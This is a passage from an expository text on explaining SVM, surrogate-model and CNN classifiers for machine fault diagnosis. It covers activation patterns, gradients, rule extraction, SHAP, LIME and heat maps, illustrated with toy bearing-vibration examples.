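Subtracting the two readings leaves only s, so the best weights are (1, −1). Sensor 2 gets as large a weight as sensor 1, although nothing from the bearing reaches it. An engineer who took the weights as evidence would inspect the pump, and one who also trusted the minus sign would conclude that a quiet pump indicates a damaged bearing. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two weights justify only the conclusion that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

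A channel without any signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes average +1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and zero in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Channel 1 alone correlates at 0.83 with the class label and channel 2 at 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

The size of the misleading weight depends on how much noise the sensors share. If each sensor in the pump example also has its own noise, as strong as the rumble, the best weights become (1, −0.5). With no shared rumble, sensor 2 gets a weight of zero. Haufe and colleagues show that weights are safe to read directly only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of brain data. It is rarely true of machine data either, since sensors bolted to one frame pick up the same vibrations,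 and root mean square and the height of the envelope spectrum both tend to rise when a machine runs harder.

Their remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the classifier's score:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

The resulting list is called an activation pattern. In the pump example, the score is s, and sensor 2 contains only d, which is unrelated to s, so its covariance with s is zero. In the example with the weights 1 and 2, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly leaves out channel 2. The calculation needs only the weights and the data, and the model doesn't have to be retrained.

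If sensor 2 comes loose and reads zero, the score changes from s to s + d. This change can be predicted correctly only from the weights, but an engineer looking for the damage needs the pattern. Neither can distinguish a fault from a shortcut. If a power-supply hum accompanied every faulty recording, an input that contained only the hum would also have a large covariance with the score.

### The slope of an RBF score

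An RBF kernel has no fixed weight per feature, because the influence of a feature depends on where the recording lies among the support vectors. The slope of the score at that recording can take the place of the weights. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed such slopes, or gradients, as explanations of single decisions. For the RBF kernel the derivation takes two steps:

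∂k(x_i, x)/∂x_j = −2γ (x_j − x_ij) k(x_i, x)

∂f/∂x_j = −2γ Σ α_i k(x_i, x) (x_j − x_ij)

The sum can be pictured as arrows that start at the new recording. Each faulty support vector adds an arrow pointing towards it, and each healthy one adds an arrow pointing away from it. An arrow's length is proportional to the product of the support vector's weight, its similarity to the recording and its distance from it. The sum of the arrows points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

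This example uses a toy SVM with invented numbers. Its two features are kurtosis and the amplitude at the fault frequency, both standardised so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. It has a faulty support vector at (1, 2) with weight +1 and a healthy one at (0, 0) with weight −1. Its other parameters are γ = 0.5 and b = −0.05. A recording at (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.607 to the faulty case and 0.368 to the healthy case. Its score is 0.607 − 0.368 − 0.05 = 0.189, which is positive, so the SVM classifies it as faulty. The arrow towards the faulty case is 0.607 × (0, 1), and the arrow away from the healthy case is 0.368 × (1, 1). They add up to (0.368, 0.974), so near this recording the amplitude affects the score about 2.6 times as strongly as kurtosis.

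Baehrens and colleagues tested gradients on a problem where chemists already knew many of the answers. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, which also uses an RBF kernel but outputs a probability, to predict whether a compound causes mutations. Each of the 6,512 compounds was described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. The gradients also showed that epoxides, a group of reactive structures, raised the predicted risk in most compounds but not in steroids, an exception that a single weight per feature would have hidden. Toxicologists had documented this exception in the 1980s.

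The trouble starts when a recording moves away from the training cases. In the toy SVM, keep kurtosis at 1 and raise the amplitude:

| Amplitude | Score | Label | Slope for kurtosis | Slope for amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | Faulty | 0.368 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 0.550 | Faulty | 0.007 | −0.586 |
| 5 | −0.039 | Healthy | 0.000 | −0.033 |

A recording with an amplitude of 5 has by far the strongest fault signal of the three, yet the SVM labels it "healthy". It is so far from both support vectors that its similarity to the faulty one is only 0.011, too small to offset b. The slope for amplitude at this recording is negative, as if a stronger signal at the fault frequency were a sign of health.

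Baehrens and colleagues describe the same failure for an SVM trained on two clusters of points along a line. Beyond the clusters the RBF score flattens towards a constant, so the slope at the outer edges points the wrong way. They note that for their Gaussian process the misleading arrows are so short that they barely matter. In the toy SVM the arrow at amplitude 5 is also short, about a thirtieth of its length at amplitude 1, but software that scales every explanation to the same length would hide the difference. Even without scaling, length is not a dependable warning. At amplitude 3 the label is still correct, but the slope already has the wrong sign and is more than half as long as at amplitude 1. The score peaks at an amplitude of about 2.1, and the label does not change until about 4.4.

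These gradients are faithful because the toy SVM does compute a lower score for a stronger signal. An engineer who noticed the negative sign would have found a real defect in the classifier. The score also does not show that the recording is unlike anything in the training data, which is a separate danger in safety-critical monitoring. Shapley values can also explain the same SVM, by dividing up the score instead of measuring its slope.

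### An imitation with better-behaved slopes

The usual way to turn SVM scores into probabilities is to fit an S-shaped curve to them. This would not correct the slopes, because it stretches the score without changing the direction in which it rises. Baehrens and colleagues instead replace the SVM with an imitation:

1. Give every training case the label that the SVM assigns to it, whether or not that label is correct.
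2. Place a bell-shaped bump, called a Parzen window, on each of these cases.
3. At any new point, estimate the probability of a class as the height of that class's bumps divided by the height of all the bumps.
4. Choose the width of the bumps so that the imitation and the SVM disagree on as few cases as possible.
5. Take the gradient of the imitation's probability as the explanation.

Dividing by the total height corrects the slopes. Far from the data every bump is tiny, but the ratio still depends on which class is closer. One test used an SVM that distinguishes handwritten twos from eights in images of 256 pixels. The SVM misclassified 5% of the 100 test images, and the imitation disagreed with the SVM on 2%. The gradients showed which strokes to add to a two to turn it into an eight. They were less clear on test images than on training images, and following them did not turn every eight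 into a two.

The toy SVM shows that the remedy can make an explanation plausible but no longer faithful to the model. Suppose the two support vectors are the only training cases, and the bumps have a width of 1. At kurtosis 1 and amplitude 5, the imitation gives a fault probability of 0.9998. Its slope for amplitude is positive, so a slightly higher amplitude would raise that probability, as an engineer would expect. But the SVM labels this recording healthy and would do so at every higher amplitude. The 2% disagreement in the digit test would not reveal such a problem, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

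The width of the bumps involves the same trade-off. In another example, Baehrens and colleagues chose the width that best matched the SVM and got gradients of zero throughout the interior of each class, where the SVM's label does not change. A larger width followed the SVM less closely but gave more useful gradients, which pointed towards the boundary. When the width was too large, some gradients pointed the wrong way. Even with a good width, the gradient is zero wherever the probability peaks, such as at the centre of a class that lies between two clusters of the other class. Second derivatives can then show which feature matters, but not whether raising or lowering it changes the label.

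Two SVMs that assign the same label to every input get identical explanations from this method, even if their scores differ. An engineer who wants to know how close a bearing came to the alarm threshold therefore also needs the original score.

### Turning the boundary into rules

A gradient describes one recording. Rules of the form "if the amplitude is above this limit, then faulty" can describe the whole classifier, and engineers already use such limits for alarms. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, introduced one of the first methods for obtaining rules from an SVM, called SVM+Prototypes. Each rule is a box in the space of features, and the method builds the boxes as follows:

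1. Train the SVM.
2. For each class, compute a prototype, the centre of a cluster of its cases. Start with one cluster per class.
3. Find the support vector in the cluster that is farthest from the prototype. Draw a box with the prototype at its centre and that support vector at a corner.
4. Test the box for overlap with the other class. It fails if its prototype or one of its corners belongs to the other class, or if it contains a support vector of the other class.
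5. Turn each box that passes into a rule. Regroup the cases from the failed boxes into one more cluster than there were failed boxes, and go back to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, turn all the remaining boxes into rules, even those that failed.

Suppose the faulty recordings in the toy example are centred on (1.5, 3). The faulty support vector at (1, 2) becomes a corner of a box that runs from 1 to 2 in kurtosis and from 2 to 4 in amplitude. The SVM's score is positive at all four corners, so the rule is "if kurtosis is between 1 and 2 and amplitude is between 2 and 4, then faulty". An engineer would ask why a fault should have a maximum amplitude, so the rule reveals a defect that the imitation hides. The rule also leaves out the recording at (1, 1), which the SVM labels faulty.

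Núñez and colleagues tested the method on 12 artificial data sets. The rules' error was within four percentage points of the SVM's, and the rules used one to six conditions in place of 7 to 37 support vectors. On a standard set of iris measurements, the average error was 3% for the SVM and 4.7% for the box rules. One rule identified the species *versicolor* by a range for each of the four petal and sepal measurements.

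Rules and an SVM with similar error rates can still make different decisions. If each has an error of 5%, they could disagree on as many as 10% of the cases. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, 2008) therefore uses fidelity, the percentage of test cases to which the rules and the SVM give the same label. Rules with high fidelity can still be inaccurate, because rules that copy a poor SVM also copy its mistakes. Fidelity also depends on the test cases, as does the 2% disagreement of the Parzen imitation, and a set of ordinary recordings would not show what happens at an amplitude of 5.

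Martens and colleagues identify two drawbacks of SVM+Prototypes. The boxes can overlap or leave gaps, so a new case may match conflicting rules or none. Every rule also contains every feature, which makes the rules hard to read when there are many features.

Another method uses the SVM only to label cases and lets a standard rule-learning program find the rules. *Decompositional rule extraction from support vector machines by active learning* (2009) describes a version called ALBA (Active Learning-Based Approach). It generates artificial cases close to the support vectors, which usually lie near the boundary between the classes, and has the SVM label them. This gives the rule learner many more examples where classification is hardest, with labels free of the noise in the original data. In experiments on several public data sets, the added cases made the rules more accurate and easier to understand.

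The learner's rules can leave out some features, but they can also apply far beyond the cases that produced them. For example, artificial cases scattered closely around the toy SVM's two support vectors might yield the rule "if amplitude is above 1, then faulty". An engineer would probably accept this short, sensible rule, but at an amplitude of 5 it gives "faulty" while the SVM gives "healthy".

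### How many rules a person can read

Researchers usually measure the readability of a rule set by the number of rules and conditions per rule. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, extracted rules from neural networks, SVMs and combinations of small decision trees on 25 two-class problems. They found that simpler rule sets had higher fidelity, so a longer list of rules does not necessarily match the model more closely.

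A short list can also be misleading if its rules form an ordered chain of "if … else if … else". Each rule then applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the tenth rule has nine unstated conditions. An unordered list is longer, but an engineer can check each rule separately. Bologna and Hayashi also cite the computer scientist Alex Freitas's argument that the number of conditions behind a single prediction may matter more than the total number of rules. This fits a maintenance team that wants to understand one alarm, but a safety assessor who has to approve the whole classifier would need to read every rule.

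When a case matches no rule in Bologna and Hayashi's system, the classifier still labels it, but without an explanation. If a case matches rules for several classes, the system keeps only the rules that agree with the classifier. If all the matching rules disagree with the classifier, the system counts the rules' answer as wrong.

### Rules when only healthy data exist

A plant often has years of recordings from healthy machines and very few from faulty ones. A one-class SVM needs only the healthy recordings. It learns a boundary around them, and treats anything outside as an anomaly:

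f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ

All the weights are positive, and ρ is a threshold set in training. With an RBF kernel, the sum shrinks towards zero far from the healthy recordings, so f(x) falls towards −ρ and the label is "anomaly". The same decay made the two-class toy SVM miss a severe fault, but here it helps detect faults. The gradient points roughly back towards the healthy data, so it shows which features of a recording differ from those data. It does not show which fault is present, because the classifier was trained without examples of faults.

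Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019), in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, adapted SVM+Prototypes to this kind of classifier. The method groups the normal cases into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, using the points farthest from its centre instead of the support vectors. If a box contains an anomaly, the method splits the cases in that box into smaller clusters and draws new boxes. Every final rule therefore covers only one kind of case in the data. If a recording lies outside all the boxes for normal cases, an engineer can compare it with a nearby box to see which values would have to change, and by how much, for it to count as normal.

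They tried several versions on six data sets. One held health measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, from 42,000 people in a study of cardiovascular disease. Another held 59,844 daily records from vehicle trackers, with 61 features, including maximum coolant temperature. They compared their methods with general rule learners, such as a decision tree trained on the SVM's labels. The averages below cover all six data sets, linear and RBF kernels, and rules for both normal and anomalous cases. Coverage is the share of cases that fall under at least one rule without exceptions.

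| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, splitting each failed cluster in two | 287 | 29 | 83% |
| RuleFit (rules combined in a weighted sum) | 21 | 3.3 | 45% |
| Decision tree | 8 | 5.7 | 28% |
| SkopeRules (rules filtered from many trees) | 3 | 1.7 | 22% |

The boxes cover three times as many cases as the decision tree, but they need about 37 times as many rules, and each rule is five times as long. Nobody is likely to read 287 rules with 29 conditions each. The number of rules rose sharply on the cardiovascular and vehicle data, which had the most features. Machine data can have even more features. Barbado and colleagues cite a one-class SVM for diesel engine faults that used 130 parameters, so a single box could need 260 limits. With the splitting method, an RBF kernel needed more rules for normal cases than a linear kernel, an average of 396 against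 221, though with so few data sets the difference is only weakly significant. Barbado and colleagues had expected the RBF kernel to need fewer, because it encloses normal cases in a rounded region.

Even the long rule sets often disagreed with the SVM. Barbado and colleagues generated artificial cases close to typical real ones. Rules from the splitting method gave the same label as the SVM on 58% of these cases, and rules from Anchors, which builds a rule around one case at a time, did so on 35%. The boxes contain no exceptions in the original data, so the disagreements probably come mostly from gaps between the boxes. A plant that used the box rules for normal data in place of the SVM would get a false alarm whenever a healthy recording fell into such a gap.

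## Shapley values and local surrogate models

Shapley values and local surrogate models need only the scores that a classifier returns for altered inputs, whereas computing an SVM's gradients requires its support vectors. Both methods therefore also work for a CNN, or for a commercial program whose code is secret. They replace some of a recording's features with other values and observe how the score changes. The choice of replacement values can change the explanation more than the choice between the two methods.

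### Dividing a score between features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into an explanation method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features are the players and the classifier's score is the winnings. The contribution of feature j is

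φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the score when the features in S have the recording's values and all the others have reference values. The difference in the last bracket is the effect of adding j to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before j, so φ_j is the average effect of adding j over all orders.

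The toy SVM has only two features, which makes two orders. Take the recording at (1, 1) and use the healthy support vector at (0, 0) as the reference:

| Kurtosis | Amplitude | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 (reference) | −0.968 |
| 1 | 0 (reference) | −0.521 |
| 0 (reference) | 1 | −0.289 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.189 |

Kurtosis raises the score by 0.45 if it is added first and by 0.48 if it is added after the amplitude, for an average of 0.462. The amplitude raises it by 0.68 or 0.71, depending on the order, for an average of 0.695. The two contributions add up to 1.157, the full change in the score from −0.968 to 0.189. The amplitude's contribution is 1.5 times that of kurtosis, whereas its slope at the same point was 2.6 times as steep. The ratios differ because the slope measures the effect of a small step away from the recording, while the Shapley value covers the whole change from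 the healthy case.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the score among the features has three properties. The contributions sum to the score minus its reference value, a missing feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. This uniqueness is the main argument for SHAP, but it holds only once v is fixed. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, call the choice of v a separate design decision.

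### The reference changes the answer

Most classifiers cannot process a recording with a missing feature, so the software has to substitute a value. The three rows below explain the same SVM decision.

| What replaces a missing feature | Kurtosis | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| The healthy case, (0, 0) | 0.462 | 0.695 |
| The midpoint of the two support vectors, (0.5, 1) | 0.239 | 0 |
| Nothing: the feature drops out of the kernel | 0.316 | −0.077 |

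In the second row, all the credit goes to kurtosis and none to amplitude, because the recording has the same amplitude as the midpoint. An engineer who wants to know how this machine differs from a healthy one needs the first row, because the second compares it with a mixture of healthy and faulty cases, which is roughly what an average over a training set is.

The third row uses the method of Mohammadi and colleagues. An RBF kernel is a product with one factor per feature, exp(−γ(x_j − x_ij)²), and they remove a feature by setting its factor to 1, as if the recording matched every support vector perfectly on that feature. The amplitude of 1 lies exactly between those of the two support vectors, so on its own it favours neither class. Combined with kurtosis, it weakens the match with the faulty case more than the match with the healthy one, so its contribution is negative. The method needs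 no reference data, but the comparison it makes is harder to explain to a maintenance team.

Software usually averages over a background set of many recordings. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tests how much the choice of that set matters for signals over time. The experiment kept one test case from each of four data sets fixed, changed the background set ten times and compared the resulting maps. KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, was the most sensitive of the six methods. A new method that treats related channels and stretches of time as single players was among the steadiest.

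SHAP can fail to reveal a defect in the classifier even with a sensible reference. The toy SVM labels a recording with kurtosis 1 and amplitude 5 as healthy, although its fault signal is very strong. Against the healthy reference, the contributions are 0.226 for kurtosis and 0.703 for amplitude. Both are positive, so the explanation seems to indicate a fault, but their total is too small to bring the score above zero. The negative slope at this point was a clearer warning. To see the defect with SHAP, the engineer would have to compare several recordings and notice that the amplitude's contribution drops from 1.17 at amplitude 3 to 0.70 at amplitude 5.

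### Why software estimates Shapley values

Computing Shapley values directly requires a score for every combination of present and absent features, so d features need 2^d scores, and 20 features need about a million. Mohammadi and colleagues found that direct computation could handle at most 20 features in 20 seconds. Their method for SVMs with RBF and similar kernels avoids listing the combinations, because the product form of the kernel lets it reuse intermediate results. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of features, and they ran it on up to 1,000 features.

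For other classifiers, software estimates the values from a sample. One approach adds the features in random orders and averages the effect of adding each one. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) reports the running time for a failure-prediction model with 129 inputs and seven outputs. With 60 random samples, the software took about 375 seconds per output for 1,365 test cases, or about 44 minutes for all seven outputs.

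KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression instead. It scores a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, with one coefficient for each feature that is present. A combination with s features present gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With four features, a combination of one or three counts 1/4 and a combination of two counts 1/8. Small and large combinations count most because they show a feature's effect almost alone or with nearly everything else in place. The formula is infinite for the empty and the full combination, which forces the fitted sum to match both scores exactly. With these weights and every combination included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

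*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, compared this regression with sampling random feature orders on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. The regression was much more accurate. KernelSHAP makes a second approximation by filling in the missing features as if they were independent of the ones that are present, and taking more samples does not correct this.

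### LIME and its local imitation

A surrogate is a simple model that approximates the classifier, and a local surrogate needs to approximate it only near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as features, the words of a text or patches of an image.
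2. Make altered copies by switching off random parts. For an image, this means greying out the patch.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how far "near" extends.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, using no more than a chosen number of parts. The coefficients are the explanation.

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of sum, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats both as cases of one scheme that differ in how they choose and weight the copies. For the toy SVM, count each of the four combinations once and give them LIME weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14 for zero, one and two features switched to the healthy reference:

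| Recording | Method | Kurtosis | Amplitude | Sum | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Shapley | 0.462 | 0.695 | 1.157 | 1.157 |
| (1, 1) | LIME | 0.469 | 0.702 | 1.171 | 1.157 |
| (1, 5) | Shapley | 0.226 | 0.703 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| (1, 5) | LIME | 0.123 | 0.601 | 0.725 | 0.929 |

The methods nearly agree at (1, 1), where each feature has about the same effect whether or not the other is present. They differ at (1, 5), where the effect of kurtosis depends on amplitude: it adds 0.45 to the score at the reference amplitude but almost nothing at an amplitude of 5. LIME gives more weight to copies that keep the high amplitude, so it gives kurtosis less credit than Shapley values do. The LIME coefficients also don't add up to the change in score, and they depend on σ.

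LIME can still expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM with an RBF kernel to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The header words are a shortcut, like the power-supply hum. They were easy to spot because the explanation consisted of words that a reader could recognise as irrelevant.

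### Cutting a vibration signal into parts

A vibration signal isn't already divided into parts the way text is divided into words, so engineers usually cut the recording into segments. The earlier recording has 16,000 samples, with a blow about every 711 samples. If an engineer cuts it into ten segments of 1,600 samples, each contains two or three blows, and switching off one segment leaves about 20 blows in place. All ten segments will probably get similar, small scores. With 160 segments of 100 samples, the ones that contain a burst can stand out from the quiet ones.

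The explanation cannot show in either case that the classifier relies on the rate of the blows, or on a hum that runs through the whole recording, because neither is a part that the engineer can switch off. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, therefore apply SHAP to a signal's frequency components instead.

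Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of dividing signals into segments, using four classifiers and five data sets that ranged from hand gestures to starlight. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than how the cuts were chosen, and segments of equal length usually did at least as well as elaborate methods. Exceptions included a CNN on the starlight data, where the choice of reference also mattered. None of the data came from machines, where the time between impacts gives a natural segment length.

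They also corrected a common error in plotting the results. Suppose a segment of 1,000 samples has a contribution of 0.5 and one of 100 samples has 0.2. Software that copies each value to every sample makes the long segment look more important. Dividing by length gives 0.0005 and 0.002 per sample, so the short segment stands out, and the values in each segment again add up to its contribution. This improved the quality scores in the vast majority of cases. *ShapeX* (2025) instead places segments where the signal matches short shapes that a network has learned. In a bearing signal, such a method might keep each burst in one piece.

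### SHAP on bearing classifiers

The problem of segments does not arise for a classifier that takes a short list of measured features. Brusa, Cibrario and colleagues tested SHAP on two such classifiers in *Explainable AI for Machine Fault Diagnosis* (2023): an SVM with an RBF kernel and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case like the training cases most similar to it. They used roller bearings with an outer diameter of 360 mm, either healthy or with a small pit cut into the inner or outer ring. They took 400-millisecond windows from 90 one-minute recordings at ten speeds and three loads, and computed 23 features for each window.

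For a single segment, SHAP starts from the average probability of a class, here 0.34, which is close to one third because there are three classes. In one example, the features raise it to 0.40. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the signal's distribution is, was by far the most important feature on average over 500 segments. High skewness lowered the predicted probability of outer-ring damage in both classifiers. The shape factor, which is the root mean square divided by the mean absolute value, helped separate inner-ring from outer-ring damage, especially for the SVM.

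Brusa and colleagues then retrained both classifiers on only five features that ranked high for both: skewness, the shape factor, a measure of average amplitude and two measures of where the spectrum's energy lies. Over 100 random draws of 2,000 segments, the SVM's accuracy fell by about 1% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's rose. Both accuracies stayed above 98.5%.

The result shows that these five features are enough on this data. It is weaker evidence that SHAP picked the right five, because the study does not compare them with five chosen by another method, and many of the 23 features overlap. The random draws also put segments of the same recording into both training and test data, with about 18 training segments per recording, so data leakage affects the accuracy figures.

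Skewness may be important for a physical reason. In *CARLE*, a system that predicts a bearing's remaining life, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) associate positive skewness with impacts in one direction, such as those from dents, and negative skewness with repeated weak events, such as the start of a crack. But mounting the sensor the other way round also changes the sign of skewness, and skewness does not measure how often the balls hit a defect. SHAP shows that both classifiers depend on skewness, but not whether it is a sign of outer-ring damage in general or a peculiarity of the damaged bearing on that rig.

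### Features that move together

Several of the 23 features in Brusa and colleagues' study are related by definition. The crest factor is the highest peak divided by the root mean square, and the impulse factor is the highest peak divided by the mean absolute value, so the impulse factor always equals the crest factor times the shape factor. For example, a faulty recording might have a crest factor of 8, a shape factor of 1.5 and an impulse factor of 12, while the reference has 4, 1.25 and 5. When KernelSHAP combines the recording's crest factor with the other two reference values, the SVM has to score (8, 1.25, 5). No signal can have these values, because 8 × 1.25 is 10, not 5. Such combinations can lie far from every support vector, where an RBF score tends towards b and gives little information.

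SHAP also splits credit between overlapping features. The sensors in this study had a filter that removes any constant offset, which makes the root mean square and the standard deviation almost equal. Both are among the nine features that ranked highest for the SVM. If two features are interchangeable in every combination, SHAP gives them equal contributions, so a quantity that the engineer included twice can look half as important as it is.

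Hasan, Sohaib and Kim (2021), in *An Explainable AI-Based Fault Diagnosis Model for Bearings*, deal with the overlap between features before training. They start with 20 statistics of the signal and keep those that predict the fault better than randomly shuffled copies do. They then use Spearman's rank correlation to drop features that rank the recordings too similarly to another feature, and apply KernelSHAP to a nearest-neighbour classifier. The correlation test removes near-duplicates, but someone has to choose which of two similar features to keep, and a test on pairs can miss a relationship among three features, such as the one involving the impulse factor.

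Another reply is to keep all the features and change how the software fills in missing ones. An extension of KernelSHAP that Brusa and colleagues describe estimates the missing values from the ones that are present, which avoids impossible combinations and gives a conditional Shapley value. In the pump example, the classifier subtracts sensor 2, which picks up only the rumble, from sensor 1, which also picks up the fault signal. Assume that the fault signal and rumble are independent, average zero and are equally strong. In one recording the fault signal is 2 and the rumble is 1, so the readings are 3 and 1 and the score is 2.

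| Classifier | Method | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 minus sensor 2 | Replace missing readings with the average | 3 | −1 |
| Sensor 1 minus sensor 2 | Conditional | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Sensor 1 only | Replace missing readings with the average | 3 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 only | Conditional | 2.5 | 0.5 |

For a linear classifier, replacing features with their averages gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average, as Lundberg and Lee show. Sensor 2 therefore gets −1, which an engineer could misread as evidence from the pump that the bearing is sound, the same mistake as reading the weights directly. The conditional method gives sensor 2 only a small positive value, because a rumble of 1 alone is not evidence about the fault but helps to interpret sensor 1. The last row shows a drawback of the conditional method, which gives sensor 2 a value of 0.5 because its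 reading helps to predict sensor 1, even though this classifier ignores sensor 2 completely.

An engineer who wants to know which inputs affect the classifier should therefore replace values with reference values, even though some of the resulting combinations are impossible. The conditional version describes how informative each reading is about the score in data like the training data. Neither version identifies the cause of a fault. A high contribution from skewness does not mean that skewness damaged the bearing, and filtering the signal to reduce skewness would change the label without repairing the bearing.

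Grouping features avoids part of the dilemma. If the crest, shape and impulse factors always switch together, no combination breaks the dependence between them, and the group gets one contribution. The engineer loses the separate values, but these meant little anyway. *GroupSegment-SHAP* forms such groups from the dependence between channels. Grouping may make explanations steadier, but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

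### Contributions from features without names

Razzaq and Zhao use seven features per sensor, including energy, dominant frequency and kurtosis, and state what each may indicate about a bearing. An exact Shapley calculation for one sensor would need only 2^7 = 128 combinations of features, and a maintenance team would understand the terms of the result. When a CNN supplies the features, SHAP attributes the prediction to numbers that have no such meaning.

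Saouli, Touba and Boudiaf (2025), in *Hybrid Diagnostic Framework for Interpretable Bearing Fault Classification* (*Sensors*), built a system of this kind for the Case Western data. They cut the vibration signal into pieces of 4,096 samples and wrote each piece row by row into a 64-by-64-pixel image. From each image they extracted 4,096 learned features using one of the last layers of VGG19, a CNN trained on photographs of everyday objects. They selected features in two stages, first keeping those whose averages differ most between fault classes relative to the spread within each class, then those whose random shuffling most reduced a classifier's accuracy. An SVM with a polynomial kernel made the diagnosis.

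In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the images is tested once by a model trained on the rest, the SVM reached 100% on four classes and 99.66% on ten. It had already reached 100% and 99.25% without feature selection, so selection mainly saved time, cutting it from 34 seconds to 6.8 on the larger set. Saouli and colleagues kept the test images out of feature selection and training in every fold. But the ten classes are combinations of fault type and size, and each faulty class comes from a single damaged bearing, so images of the same bearing are in both the training and test sets.

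SHAP then ranked the learned features. Low values of feature n283 raised the score for inner-ring faults and lowered it for outer-ring faults, and high values of n416 did the opposite. Saouli and colleagues conclude that the features linked to inner-ring faults capture brief, high-frequency impacts and those linked to outer-ring faults capture periodic patterns, but they report no test of this. The SHAP values could have been the same if n283 responded to some other difference between the bearings in the collection.

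Each row of the image holds 64 samples of a signal recorded at 12,000 samples a second, so vibration at any multiple of 187.5 Hz lines up from row to row and produces vertical stripes. Other frequencies produce slanted stripes. A filter trained on photographs could respond to the angle of the stripes, which depends on the row length as well as on the machine.

The contributions of n283 and n416 may well be faithful to the SVM, but the SVM is only the last step of the diagnosis. SHAP can also treat the image conversion, VGG19 and the SVM as a single classifier and divide the score among parts of the original signal. An engineer could investigate what n283 responds to by changing one known property of the signal, such as the rate of the blows, and seeing whether n283 changes.

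## Heat maps for convolutional networks

An engineer who has the whole CNN, not just its scores, can trace a diagnosis back to the signal without testing learned features one by one. Software makes a heat map by working backward through the network's layers, from the output score to the input, and giving every sample of the recording its own score. One backward pass covers all 16,000 samples of a recording, while SHAP would have to run the network on many altered copies.

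Several methods produce heat maps for convolutional networks, and their maps of the same decision can differ greatly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a study should report them along with its heat map.

### The plain gradient

The simplest heat map shows how steeply the score changes with each sample. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treat the network as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of one input x_0:

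S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂x at x_0

Here S_c is the score for class c before the network converts scores into probabilities. The map shows the absolute value of w at each sample or pixel. Baehrens and colleagues had proposed using the same kind of slope to explain other classifiers, including SVMs.

To find w, the software starts with a slope of 1 at the score and works back one layer at a time. A filter multiplies each slope by its weights and passes the products to the samples it covered. A rectifier, which replaces negative totals with zero, passes the slope back where its total was positive and zero elsewhere. Pooling passes the slope only to the largest value in each group.

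A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss an important input when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only reason that the score is not zero. If x were the strength of a burst, the heat map would leave this burst blank because making it slightly stronger or weaker would not change the score.

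### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by starting from a reference input x′ and averaging the slopes along the straight line from there to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the network's score, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in f.

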